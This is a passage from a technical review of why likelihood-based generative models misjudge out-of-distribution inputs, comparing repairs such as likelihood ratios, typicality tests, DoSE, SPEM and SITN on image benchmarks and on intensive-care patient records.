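The entropy decomposition is an identity, so it holds for both good and bad models. It doesn't determine how large each term is for real images, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in many dimensions. They also concede that poor model fit may be partly to blame. If house numbers never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model of it would give them a density of zero, but real models evidently give them a positive density.

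### Which properties of an image raise its likelihood

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues argue that simpler images get higher likelihoods, regardless of what they show. They scored 12 datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihoods, followed by three sets of grey-scale images with large black backgrounds. Random noise got the lowest, below traffic signs and a set of varied photographs.

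An image's complexity can be measured by compressing it without loss and counting the bits per dimension in the resulting file. The correlation between this figure and the log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for those trained on FashionMNIST. The size of a compressed file would therefore detect OOD images about as well as the likelihood from a large neural network.

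In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues started with random noise, averaged it over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and scored the result at each step. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. They attribute the rise to complexity, but averaging also moves pixel values towards middle grey. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 independent pixels halves the standard deviation, and the grey-scale test by Nalisnick and colleagues suggests that this smaller spread alone would raise the likelihood, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

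In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trace the failure to local correlations between pixels. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's summary, flows learn generic image features, which dominate the likelihood. A layer in a flow such as Glow copies half its values unchanged and uses them to shift and rescale the rest. It can therefore predict values from their neighbours, which works on almost any natural image. According to Kim and Yoon, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed changing which values each layer copies.

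A simplified example shows how much such correlations can matter. Suppose every pixel value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and neighbouring values in the training images have a correlation of 0.95. A model trained on these images predicts each value as 0.95 times the previous one, with an error variance of 0.0975. On smoother images, where the correlation is 0.99 but individual pixels vary as before, the error variance falls to 0.0215. The log-density rises by 0.39 nats per value, or about 1,200 nats over 3,072 values. Images with no correlation between neighbours would score more than 9 nats per value lower than the training images. This fits the order that Serrà and colleagues observed, with smooth images rated highest and noise lowest, and it does not require the unfamiliar images to be greyer.

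The background is another source of easily predicted values. When Ren and colleagues mapped how much each pixel contributed to the likelihood of FashionMNIST and MNIST images, black background pixels contributed most. The correlation between an image's share of black pixels and its likelihood was 0.85. An image of a handwritten digit has more black background than an image of a shirt, so it gets a higher likelihood. GC-content plays a similar role in their account of the DNA results.

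These explanations overlap, since an image with a large uniform background is also smooth, easy to compress and likely to come from a distribution with low entropy. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) propose a more distinct cause. A flow usually maps its data to a Gaussian with a single peak, but real datasets often consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. A continuous mapping can't split one peak into two separate clusters, so it leaves a region of high density connecting them, where no training data lie.

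Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a Glow on only the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. When they replaced the single peak with two, the average log-likelihood of handwritten digits fell from −1,372 to −2,680. But a single-peaked Glow trained only on trousers also gave the digits a high log-likelihood of −1,792. That training set has no separate clusters of trousers and shoes to bridge, so the mismatch is at most part of the explanation.

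### How irrelevant detail can reverse the ranking

An image's likelihood depends mostly on details that have little to do with what the image shows. Fetaya and colleagues found that the label accounts for almost none of it. Differences in texture, shading and noise can affect the likelihood more than the object itself does.

Morningstar and colleagues' results with upside-down images support this. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.505 for distinguishing upside-down CIFAR-10 images from upright ones. Turning an image upside down keeps its colours, its smoothness and the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which appear to determine almost the entire score.

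Random variation in irrelevant variables hides the signal that an input is unusual, and a shared shift in them can reverse that signal, so that unusual inputs receive higher densities than normal ones. Suppose that 3,071 irrelevant variables have a standard deviation of 0.9 in the OOD data instead of 1. A 10% difference is hard to see in any single variable, but together these variables raise the average log-density by about 290 nats. The one relevant variable would have to be 24 standard deviations from its mean to cancel this increase. The higher density is correct, because the irrelevant values are closer to the centre of the distribution than usual. Images are especially prone to this effect because thousands of pixels can become smoother or darker together, whereas tables of patient measurements rarely show it.

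### Comparing the likelihood with a second model

Ren and colleagues tried to cancel the irrelevant part of the likelihood by training a second density model to capture only the background. They trained it on copies of the training data in which they had replaced 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values at random. At 15%, a pattern of 12 DNA letters survives intact only 14% of the time, while a GC-content of 70% falls only to 66%. The second model can therefore still learn the GC-content but has much less chance to learn the patterns.

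Their score is the log-likelihood ratio log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the background model. Suppose an input consists of a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S that are independent. Then

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)].

If both models describe the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and only the meaningful part remains. The method therefore assumes that the two parts can be separated, and that the corruption destroys the meaningful patterns without changing the background much.

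With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On bacterial DNA it raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, better than any of the classifiers tested. The amount of corruption was chosen using other OOD data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the method had some information about unfamiliar inputs, though not about the ones in the final test.

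The method did not transfer well to Glow. Morningstar and colleagues applied it with a corruption rate of 15%, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed at 0.064 and the figures for the other OOD datasets hardly changed. Subtracting the background score therefore had almost no effect on the ranking. The researchers suggest that some models may not separate background from meaning the way autoregressive models do.

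Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor in place of the trained background model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where both terms are in bits per dimension, L(x) is the size of the compressed image, and a higher score means a more unusual input. Take the average likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues reported, and suppose that a compressor needs 5.0 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.5 for a house number. The score is 3.46 − 5.0 = −1.54 for the photograph and 2.39 − 3.5 = −1.11 for the house number, which now looks more unusual. The flow's advantage over the compressor is smaller on images it has not trained on.

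This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that encodes an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L). The method needs no extra training and no examples of OOD data. But it assumes that the compressor describes all kinds of images about equally well, and that training gives the density model an advantage only on familiar ones.

For models trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and to 0.929 with PixelCNN++. On CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, the AUROC was only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. These figures may overstate how well the method detects OOD images, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the images the model had trained on. Under the same comparison, unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 with Glow, although they are not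 OOD.

### What the second model has to cover

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why a ratio can help. For a reference model r, the average over any distribution Q is

E_Q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p_θ).

The entropy H(Q) cancels in the ratio, but the ratio can still fail if the reference model describes the OOD data much worse than it describes the training data.

If the reference for the two normal distributions is a broader normal distribution with standard deviation 2, the average ratio is 0.32 nats per dimension for the training distribution and 0.69 for the narrow one. The narrow inputs still look more normal, even though the entropy no longer appears in the formula, because the reference gives them too little density.

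If the reference instead draws half of its images from the broad distribution and half from the narrow one, the average ratio for 3,072 dimensions is about 0.7 nats per image for the training data and −5,550 for the narrow images, so the narrow images are easy to detect. A reference has to cover the kind of OOD data that the detector will receive. General-purpose compressors cover smooth images because they compress them into short files.

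### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon change the input instead of subtracting a second score. In a preliminary experiment, they added random noise to SVHN images but not to the CIFAR-10 or CelebA images on which they had trained Glow. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. This is less than three of the 256 brightness levels, far too little to hide the digits.

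The example with correlated pixels suggests why such a small amount of noise matters. When neighbouring values predict each other well, the model assigns high density to small prediction errors, and noise makes the errors larger. For the smooth images with a correlation of 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cancels the whole advantage. In the example with independent variables, the standard deviation would have to be almost 1.

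A real detector doesn't know which images are OOD, so it can't add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon's method, called SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), estimates this from the features of a separate image network. It works as follows:

1. A ResNet-152 that someone has already trained on ImageNet converts every training image into a feature vector, and the method stores these vectors.
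2. For a new image, it computes λ, the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and any stored vector. Identical directions give 1.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the image, where α controls the overall strength. The main experiments use α = 0.4.
4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image, and a low value is a warning.

Kim and Yoon derive a lower bound on the resulting gap in average log-likelihood. The bound rises as the noise on the OOD data increases. It requires λ to be lower for OOD images than for ordinary ones, so the method assumes that a pretrained classifier's features can already distinguish the two.

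### How the repairs compare

Kim and Yoon used residual flows to test their method and the earlier repairs on ten pairs of datasets. The AUROCs for seven of the pairs are below.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected | Likelihood ratio | SPEM | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
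| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older repairs improved detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but made it much worse elsewhere. A flow trained on digits detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.979, and the complexity correction reduced this to 0.341. Clothing takes more bits to compress than digits, and subtracting those bits outweighed the flow's correct signal. The likelihood ratio did even worse on this pair. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN also varies widely between studies, from 0.064 with Morningstar and colleagues' Glow to 0.93 with Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++.

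SPEM did well on all ten pairs, but the similarity λ alone did as well or better on nine of them and was 0.0003 behind on the tenth. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats λ. In another test, they replaced the image with pure noise whose strength was set by λ. This worked about as well as adding the noise to the image. Nearly all of SPEM's success in these tests therefore seems to come from the pretrained classifier's features, not from the density model.

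Kim and Yoon reply that the flow can still contribute when the similarity is less reliable. They replaced λ with random numbers that distinguished ordinary from OOD inputs with an AUROC of about 0.76, and SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But they tested flows trained on SVHN, which don't have the problem. These flows' likelihood alone reached at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so adding noise according to an unreliable similarity made detection much worse.

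Recent benchmarks give little evidence of how these repairs compare with other current detectors. The main image comparison in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* covers ten classifier-based scores and two diffusion-based ones, but no likelihood ratio or complexity-corrected likelihood. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average AUROC with CIFAR-10 as training data (0.842), and the paper's own diffusion method, which doesn't use the likelihood, had the best with ImageNet (0.740). The OOD images include altered copies of the training images and other difficult cases, so these averages can't be compared with the near-perfect figures that Kim and Yoon report for easier pairs.

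## Whether a perfect density model would be enough

Poorly fitted models may cause some of the failures on images, and better models might avoid them. But even someone who knew p(x) exactly would have trouble using it to detect unusual inputs. Density depends on the scale of the variables, the inputs with the highest density can be ones that never occur, and p(x) contains no information about what unusual inputs look like.

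### Density depends on the scale

Take a laboratory value x whose logarithm follows a standard normal distribution. Many laboratory values have roughly this shape, with a long tail of high results. The median is 1, about 1% of patients have a value below 0.1, and 24% have a value above 2. So 2 is an ordinary result and 0.1 is a rare one. But the density of x is

p(x) = e^(−(log x)²/2) / (x√(2π)),

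which is higher at 0.1 than at 2.

| Value | Density on the raw scale | Density on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The ranking reverses because density is probability per unit of length, and taking logarithms changes lengths by different amounts in different places. The interval from 0.1 to 0.11 is 0.01 wide on the raw scale and 0.095 wide on the log scale. The interval from 2 to 2.01 is also 0.01 wide on the raw scale, but only 0.005 wide on the log scale. Each interval contains the same patients on both scales. In general, if y is a new variable computed from x by an invertible function,

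p_Y(y) = p_X(x) |dx/dy|.

Changing the variable from x to y = log x multiplies the density by |dx/dy| = x. The density at x = 0.1 falls from 0.28 to 0.028 and the density at x = 2 rises from 0.157 to 0.31, which reverses their ranking. Only a nonlinear change can do this, because a linear one, such as converting mmol/L to mg/dL, divides every density by the same number.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that such changes of variable make densities less meaningful than people had thought, even without estimation errors or the difficulties of many dimensions. They conclude that detecting anomalies by likelihood relies on strong, unstated assumptions, which people should make explicit. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) illustrate a similar reversal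 with another transformation and call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent".

A suitable transformation can in fact produce any ranking at all. Let s(x) be any positive, continuous function, and replace the first variable x₁ with

y₁ = ∫ p(x)/s(x) dx₁,

leaving the other variables unchanged. The transformation is invertible because y₁ always rises with x₁. It stretches space by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point, so the new density is p(x) divided by that factor, which is s(x). If s is constant, every input gets the same density and the score is useless, although the transformation has lost no information about the input.

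Nobody would choose such a contrived scale by accident. The choice between ordinary scales, such as raw and log, matters mostly for moderately unusual values, like the 0.1 above, and less for gross errors. The mistyped potassium of 45, for example, is 68 standard deviations above the mean on the raw scale and about 17 on the log scale, so a density score flags it on both.

Some other quantities do not depend on the scale. The share of patients with a value below 0.1 is 1% on any scale, so a percentile limit on a single column always flags the same patients. The ideal label probabilities p(y|x) also stay the same, because the factor |dx/dy| cancels in Bayes' rule.

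### The densest input can be one that never occurs

With many variables, the point of highest density can be very unlike any real input. If a record has 1,000 independent standard normal variables, the density is highest at the centre, where every variable equals its mean. But a random record's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about √1000, or 31.6. Nearly all records lie between 29 and 34 from the centre.

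The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), while the amount of space at that distance grows as r⁹⁹⁹. Their product is largest at r = 31.6, so most records lie near that distance. The density at the centre is about e⁵⁰⁰ times as high as at an ordinary record, but there is almost no space there.

Suppose a software fault replaces each of the 1,000 measurements in a patient's record with its average across all patients. No real patient has such a record, but a density score rates it as the most normal record possible.

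The typical set excludes it. An input belongs to the typical set if its negative log-density is close to the entropy H, which is the average negative log-density of the distribution:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For d independent standard normal variables, this condition becomes ½ |‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The typical set is therefore a thin shell with radius √d.

### Typicality tests

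Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose this as the reason why flows trained on CIFAR-10 give high likelihoods to house numbers. They point out that such a flow never generates images that look like house numbers. Similarly, a model trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any image tested, but never generated one. Their test flags inputs with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. It works on a batch of M inputs:

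1. Compute the average of −log p(x) over the training data, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many random batches of M inputs from ordinary data held back from training, and record how far each batch's average lies from the training average.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away than the threshold, in either direction.

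The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged with Glow. It flagged at most 2% of ordinary batches.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging M scores divides their random variation by √M. But the test treats the whole batch as either ordinary or unfamiliar. A hospital could use it to check whether a new machine has changed its measurements, though it would be poor at finding one mistyped record among ten.

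The test fails when unfamiliar images have the same likelihoods as ordinary ones. Using a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of letters, even with 25 images per batch. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same average likelihood as new faces. Nalisnick and colleagues see these cases as a fundamental limitation of likelihoods.

Morningstar and colleagues disagree about the faces. CIFAR-10 images and faces have similar log-likelihoods, but they differ clearly when the two terms of the log-likelihood (the log-density of the transformed input and the correction for stretching) are plotted separately. Their method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), uses this difference. It computes several summary statistics for each training input, estimates how common the values of each statistic are, and flags inputs with rare values. It uses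 three statistics for Glow, the log-likelihood and its two terms, and five for a variational autoencoder. The results below compare a typicality test on single images with a version of DoSE that adds up the log-densities of the separate statistics.

| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality, one image | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
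| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |

The typicality test corrects the reversed ranking of house numbers, but it does somewhat worse than likelihood where low likelihood was already the right signal, as with the faces in the second row. Neither method does much better than guessing on new classes of object or on upside-down images. The typicality test also gives false alarms on ordinary images with plain backgrounds, because CIFAR-10 contains some very simple images with very high likelihoods.

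Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of statistic. The record with 1,000 average values is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre, but perfectly typical in the mean of its values, which is zero. A record whose 1,000 values are all exactly one standard deviation above average is √1000 from the centre, so its density is typical and it passes the test. But the mean of its values is 1, which is 31.6 standard deviations from what random records produce. Typicality also depends on the scale of the variables, because its definition uses the density p(x).

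### What better models can and cannot fix

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) rejected typicality as the explanation for why density models rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 images, and attributed the ranking to errors in the fitted models instead. On this view, a perfect model would not rank them that way.

One result from the typicality experiments supports this view. The entropy can be estimated from the training data or from images that the model generates. A perfect model would give nearly the same estimate either way, but detection was markedly better when the estimate came from the training data. The models therefore differed from the data in ways that affected the likelihood.

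Even a perfect density model can fail when unusual inputs could also have come from the training distribution, as when they follow a narrow normal distribution inside a broad one used for training. Images of house numbers and animals do not overlap like this, but patients with a new disease may well have ordinary measurements.

No detector can work against every kind of unusual input. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary records. If the unusual records resemble a random sample of the other 99%, the detector catches none of them. If they resemble only the half of ordinary records that the detector scores as most normal, its AUROC is 0.25. This holds for any score, including one based on a perfect p(x). Järve and colleagues cite a related proof by Fang and others that a detector cannot learn to recognise all out-of-distribution data perfectly from in-distribution data alone.

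### Comparing an input with possible anomalies

A detector needs some assumption about the anomalies. If they have density q(x), the best score is the ratio

r(x) = q(x) / p(x).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most anomalies at every false-positive rate, and therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. Rescaling the variables does not change the ratio, because it multiplies q(x) and p(x) by the same factor.

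The ratio can distinguish a patient whose potassium really is 8 from one whose 4.5 was recorded as 45. Suppose correct potassium values are normally distributed with mean 4.2, standard deviation 0.6 and density p(x), and the only errors are missing decimal points, which multiply a value by ten. Erroneous values then have density q(x) = p(x/10)/10. A density score would flag both patients, since even 8 is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. But the ratio q(x)/p(x) is enormous at 45 and only about 5.5 at 8. If one value in 1,000 is missing its decimal point, a recorded 45 is almost certainly an error, while a recorded 8 has about a 0.5% chance of being one. Real patients reach 8 more often than a normal distribution predicts, which makes an error even less likely.

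Usually nobody knows q(x), but Bishop assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly, which makes q(x) a constant c and the ratio c/p(x). Ranking inputs by low density then gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. Järve and colleagues use this to prove that a density score has the highest possible AUROC under Bishop's assumption. The novel inputs must be spread over a limited region, because a uniform distribution over an infinite space does not exist.

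The density score can also be optimal for other kinds of anomalies. If ordinary inputs follow a standard normal distribution and anomalies follow a broader normal distribution with the same centre, the ratio of anomaly density to ordinary density still rises as the ordinary density falls. If the anomaly distribution is narrower, the ratio falls instead, and the density score ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order.

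Whether anomalies are uniform depends on the scale. Suppose that faulty readings of the laboratory value are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 100 on the raw scale. Then half of them are above 50, and a reading of 2 is 1.8 times as suspicious as one of 0.1. If they are uniform on the log scale instead, half are below 1, and a reading of 0.1 is 11 times as suspicious as one of 2. Someone who takes logarithms before fitting a density model changes the implicit assumption about errors, perhaps without noticing.

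Järve and colleagues suspect that there is always a transformation that makes the anomalies uniform, and leave the question to future work. Even if they are right, finding that transformation would require knowing how the anomalies are distributed, which is the missing information.

### When a worse density model detects better

Li and colleagues make the same point about the missing q(x) with a one-dimensional example. Ordinary inputs, OOD inputs and the density model all follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for ordinary inputs, 2 for OOD inputs and an adjustable μ for the model. The perfect model has μ = 0, but detection improves as μ moves towards minus infinity, even though the model's fit to ordinary inputs gets worse without limit.

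Most of this improvement is reached by μ = −1, where the AUROC is 0.919, compared with 0.855 at μ = 0 and a maximum of 0.921. The perfect model scores values far below 0 as unusual, although the OOD inputs all tend to lie above 0, and lowering the mean corrects this.

But the worse model does better only because the OOD inputs are on the expected side. If their mean is −2 instead, the model with μ = −1 has an AUROC of 0.5, while the perfect model still has 0.855. If anomalies are equally likely on both sides, the perfect model's AUROC is 0.855 and the other's averages 0.71. Knowing where anomalies lie is therefore useful, but the example gives no general reason to prefer a bad density model.

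In their experiments with neural networks, too, better density models did not reliably detect OOD inputs better:

- They fitted a Gaussian mixture to a ResNet-50's features of ImageNet photographs, with one Gaussian per class. When they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together, the fit got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.
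- They trained normalizing flows of different sizes on celebrity faces. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on new faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond some point higher likelihoods came with a lower AUROC.
- A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist's plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It could often accurately restore noisy pictures of textures, although it had never trained on them.

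None of these models was perfect, so the experiments do not directly show how well an exact p(x) would detect unusual inputs. But they are evidence that better density models will not automatically be better detectors.

Li and colleagues also argue that a density model can describe its data in too much detail. If a training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that has learned the breeds therefore makes any dog look 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help someone detect other species. Diagnosis codes could cause the same problem in a hospital, where patients with a disease divided into many codes would look more unusual than patients with a disease that has a single code. The proposed remedy is to model a coarser description of the input that keeps only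 the differences that matter, but choosing that description again requires knowing what to detect.

### Density models of learned features

A trained classifier's features are one possible coarser description of an input. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the last-layer features of existing ResNet-18 classifiers, which they left unchanged. They calculated the log-density of each input's features by following the diffusion process as a continuous flow from the features to Gaussian noise. They also tried a simpler score, the log-density of the final noise vector, which leaves out the correction for how the flow stretches space.

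The table compares both scores with the best of six existing detectors in each row. These used the same classifiers.

| Classifier trained on | OOD images | Log-density of the features | Log-density of the noise vector | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.811 |
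| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, density scores in feature space came close to the best detectors. For house numbers alone, the log-density of the features reached 0.933, so the reversal seen with pixels did not occur. On ImageNet-200, the same method did far worse than the alternatives and was barely better than guessing on near-OOD images. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small to describe 200 classes.

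They also compared the diffusion model with simpler density models of the same features and concluded that better density estimators are better detectors. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the diffusion model scored well above a single Gaussian (0.692), a Gaussian mixture (0.629) and a kernel density estimate (0.596), which places a small bump of density on each training point. But the single Gaussian beat the more flexible mixture, and on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200 it also beat the diffusion model, scoring 0.709. Their evidence for a link between density quality and detection is therefore mixed.

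Modeling features instead of raw inputs also gives up the main advantage of a density model over a classifier, because even a perfect density model of the features can't detect unusual values of a variable that the features leave out.

### Testing the latent variables

Bomatter and colleagues keep the whole input but do not use its likelihood. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually moves each image to a point in a space of Gaussian noise. If the flow is perfect, an ordinary image of 3,072 values becomes 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so one image is a large enough sample for a statistical test.

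SITN applies two tests. The Anderson–Darling test measures how far the 3,072 numbers depart from a normal distribution, and the second test looks for correlations between them by measuring how unevenly their variation is spread across frequencies. SITN compares each result with those of ordinary images held back from training and takes the more extreme of the two. The typicality test did not flag the record in which all 1,000 values are one standard deviation above average, but the Anderson–Darling test would reject it because a normal sample does not consist of one repeated number.

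Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the earlier scores, using the same flow for all of them.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
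| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

SITN averaged an AUROC of 0.85 across 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. DoSE averaged 0.78, typicality 0.69 and the likelihood 0.59. SITN did worst on images with altered contrast, where its AUROC was 0.60.

For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, DoSE scored 0.976 in the study by Morningstar and colleagues but only 0.432 in the one by Bomatter and colleagues. The two studies used different flows, and image preparation can also make a large difference. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger CelebA faces to the size of the CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images makes them blurry and easy to tell apart from the faces. They cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging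 to shrinking.

SITN also raises false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large, plain backgrounds, because the flow doesn't turn these areas into proper noise. A better flow might fix that, but even a perfect one would not guarantee good detection. Rotating the noise space turns one perfect flow into another with the same p(x), because rotation doesn't change a standard normal distribution. But the rotation can turn the vector of 1,000 identical values into one that looks like ordinary noise, which SITN would accept. Whether SITN works therefore depends on which of many equally accurate flows training produces.

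## What tests on patient records and other tables show

Based on the two-variable example, an extreme value in an irrelevant variable should lower a density score, while a trained classifier may give no warning or even become more confident. Researchers have tested this on intensive care records by corrupting one column at a time. They have also tested whether detectors flag patients from groups missing from the training data, which is a different problem because those patients' records contain no errors.

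### A mortality task with 588 columns

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a public dataset from a hospital in Boston, and 38,072 stays from eICU, a public dataset from many American hospitals. About 13% of the patients in each dataset died.

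They kept 14 measurements that both collections contain, such as heart rate, blood pressure, glucose and blood pH. They took seven windows of each patient's series: the whole series and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. For each window they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of measurements. This gives 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 columns, many of which carry nearly the same information.

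They trained eight classifiers, including logistic regression, single neural networks and several kinds of ensemble. Seven of the eight predicted deaths about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 for ranking patients who died above survivors. To detect unusual patients, they used the classifiers' largest class probability, entropy, variation between predictions and mutual information. They compared these scores with two density models, an autoencoder and probabilistic PCA.

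### Multiplying one column by up to 10,000

In the first test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They measured how well each score distinguished the altered records from the originals, and averaged the results for each factor across 100 columns.

Most of the classifiers did worse as the values became more extreme. Their AUROCs fell far below 0.5 with every measure of uncertainty, so they were usually more confident about a corrupted record than about a genuine one. Small leftover weights on the columns would produce this pattern. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA did not show this pattern and detected the corrupted records.

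Two classifiers were exceptions. One was an anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each member's weights towards a separate set of random values. The other used Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution over each weight and makes predictions with several random draws of the weights. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors keep the members different, so that they disagree far from the training data. They attribute the success of Bayes-by-Backprop more to underfitting. It predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU. The anchored ensemble predicted death almost as well as an ordinary ensemble (0.837 against 0.847 on MIMIC-III).

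In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná repeated the test with seven density-based detectors and 17 that use a trained classifier. They applied each of the 17 to a plain network, a ResNet, and a transformer designed for tables. The table gives some of their AUROCs on eICU.

| Detector | Column × 10 | Column × 100 | Column × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
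| Probabilistic PCA | 0.807 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.702 | 0.821 | 0.877 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet features | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Mahalanobis distance, transformer features | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| Largest probability, plain network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Largest probability, ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Largest probability, transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |

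The largest probability failed badly with the plain network and the ResNet, but the Mahalanobis distance in the same ResNet's features did as well as the density models once the factor reached 100, so these features had evidently not discarded most of the columns. At a factor of 10, the transformer's confidence was no better than guessing, but it improved as the values became more extreme. On a small two-dimensional problem, though, its confidence rose with distance from the data in some directions.

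Not every density-based detector worked. HI-VAE, a variational autoencoder for tables with mixed types of column, stayed at about 0.50 for every factor.

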